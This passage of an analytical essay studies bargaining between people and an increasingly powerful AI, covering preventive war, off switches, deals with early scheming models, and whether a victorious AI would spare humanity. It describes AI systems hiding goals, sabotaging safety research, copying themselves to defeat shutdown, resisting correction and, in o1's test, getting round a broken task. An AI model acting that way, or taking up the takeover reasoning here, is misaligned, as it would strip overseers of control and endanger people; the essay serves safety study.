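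The same reasoning favours acting early. If the AI had only a 10 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy a twentieth of each pot, people would get 0.855 per period from fighting, or 1.71 over this period and the next, compared with 1.002 from the best deal. At that stage, a preventive attack might not require violence, because a company could delete the model or decide not to train its successor.

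A stronger AI might expect a preventive attack and strike before it came. Powell points out that a first-strike advantage itself shifts power, because a side that holds back gives the advantage to its opponent. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources and whichever side struck first would have a 65 per cent chance of winning. Striking first would then be worth 52 per cent of the original resources to either side, and no split can give both sides that much.

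However, declining powers often do not attack. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union first tested one in 1949, but did not use them to stop the Soviet program. People facing a rising AI would also have to agree that it was a threat, choose a moment to attack and accept the loss of whatever the AI did for them. They might well do nothing until it was too late, even if fighting was their best choice under the model.

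### Limits that both sides would have reason to keep

If war broke out, the two sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein describes the choice as another assurance game, in which a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war only 0.1.

Human enemies have often limited how they fight because both sides had something similar to lose. An army that spares enemy civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own. An AI might have no civilians, and Goldstein doubts that people could offer it anything equivalent in return for sparing theirs. Data centres may also be in cities, so people could find it hard to attack the AI without killing other people.

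He suggests creating the missing symmetry artificially, for example by giving AI systems their own territory or by publishing a "price list", which the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear war in 1955. The list would pair each human city with a cluster of AI chips that people would destroy if the AI attacked the city. Even without trust, this would give the AI a reason to spare the cities. But the list would stop deterring the AI once it had moved its chips out of reach, so the protection would last no longer than the rest of people's power to retaliate.

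### Why elites gave people the vote

Ordinary people have faced a similar problem with human rulers. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, try to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales had been rising but fell sharply between 1871 and 1901.

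Their answer is that elites feared revolution and could not calm people with promises. In their model, the poor would always win a revolution, but it would destroy part of the economy and be worth attempting only in some periods. When the danger is high, the elite can either pay the poor or give them the vote. If the elite keeps power and pays, it will stop paying as soon as the danger passes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the elite can pay the poor at most 10 a year, that a revolution would be worth 6 a year to the poor for ever, and that the poor value each year at 90 per cent of the one before. A revolution is then worth 60 to them. If the threat returns in a fraction *q* of later years, and the elite pays this year and in only those later years, the payments are worth 10 + 90*q*. They prevent a revolution only if the threat returns in at least 56 per cent of later years. The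 vote would let the poor take 10 every year, which is worth 100, so it would prevent a revolution even if the threat never returned.

The elite can therefore make believable promises when the threat is frequent, but has to give up power when it is rare. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

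People might permanently lose the power to threaten an AI, which would make *q* zero. An offer to pay them only while they were dangerous would then be worth 10 to them, compared with 60 from a revolution. On this reasoning, people should use their leverage while they still have it to secure a lasting say in decisions.

The history fits the theory reasonably well. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, after which Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms. But their rulers might have been persuaded by the revolutionaries' ideas as well as frightened by the revolutions. Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: a change in the elite's values, competition for support between factions of the elite, and pressure from the middle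 class. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

The theory offers only limited reassurance about AI, because its model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding voters becomes harder once they have formed political parties. That difficulty comes partly from rulers' dependence on workers and soldiers, which Sharp described. An AI with automated factories and an automated army would not depend on them, and could ignore votes, parliament and the constitution even if people kept all three.

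People might also refuse to hand over control to an AI that would have made everyone richer, because they could not be sure that it would share the gains. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the Nobel prize in economics, describes a similar problem in politics, where bad institutions often survive because nobody believes a ruler's promise to reform them.

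### Treaties and battles

The history of the United States and Native Americans is a harsher test, because the weaker side lost most of its power to resist. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) ask why the two sides turned increasingly to war if both would have preferred a settlement. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article says that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the country's founding until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change slightly later, reporting that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840 and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades.

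Their explanation is that the people who wanted the land came to bear less of the burden of fighting for it. Early settlers had to fight themselves or rely on local militias, so they had good reason to negotiate. A standing army let them leave the fighting to soldiers paid by other taxpayers. Reason magazine traces this army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative emphasises the army that remained after the Civil War, whose officers' careers and budgets depended on further fighting. An AI that could send drones instead of risking anything it valued would be in a similar position to settlers who had an army to fight for them.

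The figures cannot show that the army was the main cause, because other things changed at the same time. The American Conservative notes that the Plains tribes moved with the bison herds and found it harder to enforce claims to particular land, which made it harder to buy land from them. The white population was also growing quickly, and railways made the West easier to reach.

Counting treaties also makes the early period look more peaceful than it was, because a treaty could be a surrender as well as a fair sale. In *The elasticity of force* (1992), Wood concludes that the government used its military superiority to push down the price it paid for land. The Cherokee removal would count as one treaty and no battles. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up their nation's land in the Southeast, although the Cherokee government rejected it. The army enforced the treaty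 three years later, and thousands of Cherokees died during the removal.

The history of the Black Hills bears more directly on whether a promise can outlast the power that won it. In the 1860s the Lakota and their allies fought so effectively that the United States abandoned its forts along the Bozeman Trail. The treaty of 1868 reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and after another war the United States took the land in 1877, nine years after the treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the land, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land itself.

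Before the War of 1812, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh tried to unite many Native American nations against American expansion, but some refused to join and others sided with the United States. Native Americans never fought one great preventive war as their position declined. This suggests that a divided people may lose its leverage gradually without ever using it all at once, and humanity is more divided than the nations Tecumseh tried to unite.

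### Capping or slowing AI

If the power shift causes the problem, people could try to stop it by capping AI's abilities and restricting the use of AI to build better AI, as Goldstein proposes. Powell shows that, between patient opponents, a single rise in one side's chance of winning leads to war if the rise, multiplied by the fraction of resources that would survive a war, exceeds the fraction that a war would destroy. If a war would always destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI's chance of winning could rise from 50 to 75 per cent before people had to fight. At 75 per cent, the AI would still concede up to 40 per cent of the resources in each period, which is what people could expect from fighting now. A cap that kept the AI's chance from rising above 75 per cent would therefore make a deal possible however long the future was.

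The AI might even benefit from a limit on its own power. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its strength, because this may save it from attack. For a similar purpose, European powers that won territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too. In the example with three pots, an AI that could convince others that its odds of winning would stay even might get half of each pot, worth 1.5 in total, instead of 1.2 from a war.

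Slowing AI down would help less than stopping it. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rose to 75 per cent in the second period, with a fifth of the resources still at risk, and reached 99.9 per cent only in the third. People could get a believable deal worth up to 1.8 over three periods, compared with 1.2 from fighting. But over six periods, fighting would be worth 2.4 and the best deal only about 2. The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for in 2026 would therefore not solve the commitment problem by itself. It could still be very useful if people used the extra time to improve their defences or learn how to build an AI that cared about them.

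A cap on AI ability is hard to keep because it has to hold everywhere, and any company or country could gain an advantage by secretly breaking it. People would therefore face a commitment problem among themselves as well as the one with AI. Even if the cap held, an AI could become much harder to defeat if people gave it more robots, more chips and control of more armies. There is also no obvious compromise with an AI that wants to improve itself since, as Goldstein observes, even a little self-improvement would shift some power to it.

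### Keeping the off switch

People could also insist on keeping the means to shut AI down. They already have these means, so they would not need a new concession. But Goldstein points out that a bargain over an off switch is a bargain over power. He compares it to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the territory can use it to win the next dispute. If people gave up the switch in return for a generous share of resources, they would lose the power that made the AI offer them that share.

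A series of small concessions may be more dangerous than a single large one. Powell describes a result from Fearon's later work that if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight. The rising side keeps asking for a little more, and each time the declining side is just willing to agree. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a single concession would have to raise the AI's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Patient people would therefore fight rather than give up one master switch that raised it from 50 to 80 per cent, but they might give up ten local switches that each raised it by 3 points and end up in the same position.

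People could resist this better if they drew a clear line in advance. Schelling thought limits hold best at obvious boundaries, such as a shoreline, because anyone can tell when someone has crossed one. A rule that no AI may control its own power supply would be easier to defend than a rule that AI must not become too independent.

The strongest objection is still that an off switch can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. An AI could also make the switch useless by copying itself to other computers without anyone's permission.

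### Keeping human work necessary

A government could require power stations to have human operators, or could limit the number of robots in chip factories. In the example with two later periods, people need at least 0.1 of each later pot. The AI would concede that much if its output would fall by about 10 per cent without them and it could not force them to work. With a very long future, the fall in output would have to be about 40 per cent.

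Goldstein cites the hypothesis, which has some historical support, that countries are less likely to fight their trading partners. He suggests that a rising power that profits from trade may have less reason to demand new terms. He therefore favours property and contract rights for AI systems, which would make it easier for them to trade with people.

But a law that keeps people in their jobs does not make them necessary. If robots could run the power station, the AI would lose nothing by killing the crew, even if the law required a human operator. To stay necessary, people would have to stop anyone from building such capable robots, which would be expensive. A country that kept people in its factories might fall behind one that did not, and consumers would pay more for almost everything. After a few years without any trouble from AI, voters might see the ban as a pointless subsidy and repeal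 it.

### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Another approach is to bargain before AI becomes strong. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider a misaligned AI that secretly works against its developers but has little chance of taking over. They imagine a model, CoCo-Q, that does most of a company's programming in March 2028. It hides its goals and sabotages safety research. Nobody finds out, and in December the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

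They think a deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented this. The company could have offered to fund a foundation that would promote the AI's interests, provided this did no harm. In return, CoCo-Q would reveal that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and report any security flaws it knew about. It could also disclose signals that AIs might use to cooperate secretly. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

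A weak AI has good reasons to accept a deal with people. Its developer will soon replace it, and its successor may have different goals. It might help the successor take over in the hope of a reward, but it cannot negotiate with a model that does not yet exist. Like people, it is losing power relative to newer AIs, so both have an interest in stopping a later AI from taking everything.

The share of resources people must offer an AI could rise quickly as it grows more powerful. Suppose an early AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of eventually controlling all the world's resources, and people offer it 2 per cent of them. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people will stay in control long enough to hand over this share, and a 50 per cent chance that they will then do it. The offer is worth 0.6 per cent of all resources to the AI, so it should accept. But if its chance of taking control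 were 20 per cent, people would have to offer it two-thirds of everything, and a promise that large would also be harder to believe.

These deals partly reverse the commitment problem. The AI can do some of its part immediately, for example by demonstrating a security flaw, but then it has to trust people to pay. Redwood Research regards this as the main obstacle. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue a company that breaks its word. Even negotiating is risky for the AI, because people will remember whatever it reveals, while it may forget the conversation. The foundation is meant to help by providing trustees who are legally required to represent the AI.

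Developers have made themselves harder to trust by routinely deceiving AI systems in tests. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton for companies to adopt formal honesty policies. Companies would attach an "honest" label to genuine offers, never use it in a test, and compensate AIs that they had deceived for safety reasons. Never lying to AIs at all would be more convincing, but developers would lose many of their current methods for finding out what an AI does when it thinks the stakes are real.

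There is little evidence yet that payment works. In an experiment that Transformer reports, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But the donation affected its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. The result suggests that having a way to complain can matter to a model.

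Badly designed payments could encourage scheming. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme more and keep the evidence to sell. In the same article, Peter Salib argues that an AI that confesses gives its developer a reason to retrain it or keep it out of use, so even a deal that people honour may be bad for the AI. People would have to promise it better treatment than a model usually gets after failing a safety test.

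It is also unclear whom a deal would bind. One copy of a model might agree to terms that another copy had never seen. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that every copy knows of it, but does not claim to know that this would work. A model with no hidden goals to reveal might also agree to a deal because people seemed to want it to.

Even a successful deal would not bind the stronger AI that came next. It could only give people information and help while they could still act. In the CoCo-Q story, company leaders and governments ignore calls for a slowdown because there has been no major incident. A confession from CoCo-Q might have changed their minds, but if they had deployed CoCo-R anyway, the deal would not have protected anyone.

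## What reasons to spare people would remain once they could not resist?

If a promise could not bind a much stronger AI, people who could no longer hurt it would need some other protection. The argument from resistance is that they would have none, but a single sufficient reason to spare them would prove it wrong. The main possible reasons are slight concern for human life, profit from trade, laws that AIs keep among themselves, and caution about who might be watching. The more the AI would give up by sparing people, the stronger its reason would have to be.

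### How little would it take to spare everyone?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* why an AI with no concern for people would kill them even without ill will. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze in the dark. The Sun holds far more energy than all the Earth's plants and animals, but the AI would take both if living things yielded more energy than collecting them used.

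Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the amounts matter. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that industrialised the Earth as fast as possible would ruin the climate, and keeping the planet fit for people might delay it by about a month. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, also expects a delay of less than a month, and thinks it would very probably be less than a year.

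A month's delay matters very little to an AI that plans to spread through the universe and cares as much about the distant future as the present. A billion years contains 12 billion months. Delay matters mainly because the universe is expanding, which carries some galaxies permanently out of reach.

The earlier calculations assumed that an AI would give up a ten-thousandth of what it wanted by sparing humanity. Christiano's highest guess for this fraction is 100,000 times smaller, so a very weak reason might be enough. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on protecting the environment and on not killing strangers they mostly don't care about.

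An impatient AI would lose more by sparing people. If it valued each month's output at 99 per cent of the previous month's, a month's delay would lose it 1 per cent of the total value, which is ten million times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

An AI would also lose more by sparing people if it were in a close race with another AI. If two AIs were each doubling their industry every year, and one paused for a month to protect people, its rival's industry would end up about 6 per cent larger. That might decide a war between them. Christiano thinks conflict among powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

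Keeping people alive might also take far fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as computer simulations, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. He counts simulation as survival only for people who would agree to it. An AI that chose the option requiring the fewest resources might therefore consider humanity spared when many people would regard what it did to them as death.

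### Would an AI give up even that much?

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity but denies that this would save anyone. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that the Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he would have to want to, and his wealth is no reason to expect that he does.

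Several commenters on the forum version of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* object that Arnault has given large sums to charity, about 0.1 per cent of his wealth by one estimate. Another points out that people would only be asking to keep something they already have. Both are good objections to the example, but an AI that cared nothing for people would have no more reason to grant a request to keep the sunlight than a request for a gift. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds for a completely indifferent AI unless it has something to gain by sparing people or something to fear from killing them.

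It also assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts would leave most of it alone. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI on harder problems makes it more tenacious. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of the program and made it output the answer.

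A reader of the essay offers AlphaGo as a counterexample. The program, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, often let a comfortable lead shrink to half a point by the end of a game because its training rewarded winning regardless of the margin. How much an AI seeks may therefore depend on what its developers reward. But a single AI that always sought more would be enough to darken the Earth, unless others stopped it.

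Christiano and Soares mainly disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent to humans. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine putting the chance of this as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10. Soares thinks it is almost as hard to make an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that would last as it became far more capable and reflected on its goals, as it is to solve the whole alignment problem.

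Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or from the prospect of payment by someone else. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance of a sufficient one. A reader who replied to him puts the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and thinks there is only about a 1 per cent chance that training would produce it. Nobody has built the kind of AI they describe, so these numbers mostly reflect how natural each writer finds the idea of a slightly kind AI. Christiano seems right that nobody can confidently rule out such an AI, especially among systems that learn from human writing.

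### Slight concern and a slight share

An AI with only a billionth of its concern directed at people would not necessarily give them a billionth of its resources. Suppose, using the numbers in the reply to Greenblatt, that an AI gets 1,000 units of value from each star it uses for its own purposes, gets 10 from each star it gives to people, and loses 1 for each person it kills. It would never give people a spare star, because it would get more value from using the star itself. But it would lose as much value by killing eight billion people as by giving up eight million stars, so it would leave them the Sun if that was all it had to do to keep them alive.

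The result changes if sparing people means delay. If the AI could eventually reach a billion billion stars and the delay lost it a billionth of them, it would lose a billion stars. That is far more than the eight million it would give up to keep everyone alive, so it would let people die. An AI that would lose only a tiny fraction of its resources by sparing people may therefore still let them die, unless its concern for them grows with its resources or was large to begin with.

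The AI might also care about the wrong thing. Soares thinks people who set out to preserve the environment might change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that liked something about humanity might similarly replace people with improved copies, which he would count as killing them. This objection is weaker against an AI that cared about what people wanted, because it could ask them.

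AIs with a real but tiny concern for people might never act on it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing very small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks AIs directing a huge industrial expansion might manage this better, and that they are unlikely to want to save people but never do so for this reason.

### Gains from trade

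An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive to trade with them. Because of comparative advantage, this trade could benefit the AI even if it was better than people at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that trade hot dogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
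| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is greater in buns. It makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they need and work fewer hours than they would have without trading.

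Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* gives a similar example, in which an AI hires people to repair its servers. Hiring them saves chip time, and an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers would always have a use for more of it, however capable it became. It could pay the workers with something easy for it to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

They then compare trade with war. In their prisoner's dilemma, a successful surprise attack gives the attacker a one-time payoff of 5,000. If AIs could make enforceable contracts, each exchange of goods might give each side 3, and the two sides could keep trading. After 1,667 exchanges, the AI would have earned more from trade than from an attack.

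This comparison leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the AI is extremely patient. If it valued each exchange at 99.9 per cent of the one before, all its future trade would be worth only 3,000 in total, and it would attack. The numbers are invented, but trade has to be both valuable and lasting to outweigh a large immediate prize. Salib and Goldstein also note that peace depends on having no fixed last exchange. An AI that could foresee when human work would become useless to it would know roughly when that exchange would come.

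Their evidence that trade discourages violence comes from human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The findings are encouraging, but both groups in each case could do useful work and neither was helpless, so we can't infer how well trade would protect people who were nearly useless and could not fight back.

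Yudkowsky's main objection is that comparative advantage assumes that both trading partners exist. It shows that Freedonia gains by trading with Sylvania, but not that Freedonia would gain more from the Sylvanians' hot dogs than from taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars and tractors replaced them, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

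A rough calculation shows how this might apply to people. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm on that land might produce 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run perhaps a dozen advanced AI chips. An AI that was short of electricity would keep a technician only if the technician's work was worth more to it than the work of a dozen chips. If it had plenty of electricity but could not make chips fast enough, the farmland would be worth much less to it, and the technician might be well worth keeping.

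Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could use the materials in a person's body to build a better worker. He says the horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around. Whether an AI would spare people who could not resist would then depend on what it cares about.

### Law and property among AIs

Retired people keep their houses and pensions although they no longer work and could not defend their property against the young. Younger people could take that property, but they would then have to expect the same treatment when they were old. The economist Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett both think that a similar concern might protect people in a world with many AIs. The AIs would need property rights and contracts to do business without fighting one another. Each AI would also expect newer systems to overtake it, so a rule that let the strong rob the weak would eventually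 threaten them all.

A defender of this view in the comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that the penalty for breaking the rules can be small, as long as it exceeds what the AI would gain. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, which has no army, but it would lose more than it gained. An AI that killed people for their property might similarly gain very little and face legal penalties and distrust from other AIs.

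The law would protect people better after they had become relatively poor. Suppose people own 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs took everything people had and shared it out, each would become about 0.1 per cent richer. Suppose also that a war among the AIs would destroy a fifth of their wealth. They would then do better to leave people alone if robbing them raised the chance of war by more than about half a percentage point. But if people owned half of everything, the AIs could double their wealth by taking it, and would still end up richer even if war was certain to follow.

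Salib and Goldstein mention a case in which robbing a vulnerable group harmed a much wider economy. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the property of wealthy merchants whom it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants could not get it back, and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese traders. This damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition.

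The strongest reply to Hanson and Barnett is that AIs could agree on rules that left people out. American courts enforced contracts among settlers while the government was taking Native American land, and settlers did not conclude that their own farms were unsafe. The difference between a human and a program is at least as clear as any line the settlers drew. If every AI understood that only human property was open to seizure, taking it would set no precedent for taking property from AIs.

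The AIs would still have to agree to the change, and some might object. Like the foreign creditors in Portugal, an AI that had lent people money or sold them insurance would lose money if those people died. People could give more AIs a reason to object by doing as much business as possible with many different AIs while they still had something to sell. This would help less if the AIs could compensate one another, because human property would cover at least part of the compensation.

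People could also die without anybody breaking the law. One commenter imagines farmers who can no longer pay their rent because mechanised plantations have outbid them for the land. AIs might likewise outbid most of humanity for farmland, water and electricity. Property rights would protect those who owned enough to live on, but most people do not own a farm. The rest would depend on charity, or on a pension that the AIs had to honour.

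### Who might be watching

A victorious AI could not be certain that nothing stronger existed. It might meet an AI built by another civilisation, which might see it as a dangerous partner because it had killed its own creators. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point by asking whether Bernard Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out.

The AI might also treat people well as a precaution if it could not tell whether its victory was real. Christiano suggests that a civilisation could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that treated their defeated opponents kindly.

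If sparing people took only a billionth of the AI's resources, even a small risk of being punished for killing them would justify it. A one in a million chance of losing 1 per cent of its resources would be an expected loss ten times as large as what sparing them would take. But an observer might equally reward an AI for something else, such as expanding quickly or eliminating possible rivals, and nobody has evidence about which kind of observer is more common. Soares considers much of this reasoning confused. He finds it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains to sell to aliens, but it could kill the people first. Greenblatt takes these possibilities more seriously, but accepts that they would influence only an AI that cared about at least some of them.

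### How people have treated the powerless

Hume thought that compassion would be the only check on our treatment of creatures who could not resist us. People have sometimes shown such compassion. The Indian government forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, partly because the islanders may have no immunity to common diseases. They number perhaps a hundred and fight with bows and spears, so India could seize the island in a day. Their arrows may frighten off fishermen, but they are not why the Indian navy leaves the island alone. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed there in 2018, India did not retaliate.

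The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had no such protection. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived, many with guns. There were roughly 1,700 Moriori, but their law forbade killing, and a council decided to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after years of slavery and disease, only about 100 were left.

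North Sentinel Island is a counterexample to any claim that the strong never spare those who cannot hurt them. The invasion of the Chathams shows how little an offer of peace may matter to people who want the land. The stakes were also very different, since India has almost no use for the island, while the invaders of the Chathams had come to live there.

We can't infer much about AI from either case. Human compassion evolved in animals that raise helpless children and depend on one another, and even so it did not protect the Moriori. An AI would have a different origin, so it might have less compassion than people, or more if its developers succeeded in training it to be kind. Our treatment of other species is perhaps a closer comparison, though a discouraging one. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter observes that people have driven millions of harmless species to extinction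 and set aside only small areas of low-value land as national parks, mostly for their own pleasure. Another replies that the Earth probably makes up no larger a share of the solar system's planetary mass than national parks do of the Earth's land.

### Values, circumstances and other people's leverage

The reasons to spare people differ in what they depend on, and so in what could take them away.

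| Reason to spare people | What it depends on | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight concern for them | The AI's values | Complete indifference, a high price, or concern for something that only resembles people |
| Gains from trade | The AI's circumstances | A cheaper substitute for human work, or a shortage of something people consume |
| Law among AIs | Leverage held by other AIs | Victory by one AI, or an agreement that leaves people out |
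| Caution about observers | Leverage that the AI thinks someone else may hold | Confidence that nobody is watching, or that they would not mind |

A single AI that cared about people could also protect them from the others. If keeping people alive took a billionth of the world's resources, an AI with a thousandth would have a million times what it needed, and could give the other AIs some of the rest in exchange for leaving people alone. But it would have to be strong enough to stop the others from taking what it had.

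It would be hard for people to have all these protections at once. A world with many AIs offers the best hope of useful laws and a powerful friend, but the AIs might be racing so hard that none of them could risk a month's delay to spare people. A single AI that had beaten all its rivals would give up very little by sparing people, but no other AI could make it do so. Once it no longer needed human work, people's lives would depend on its concern for them, or on its fear of someone it had never met.
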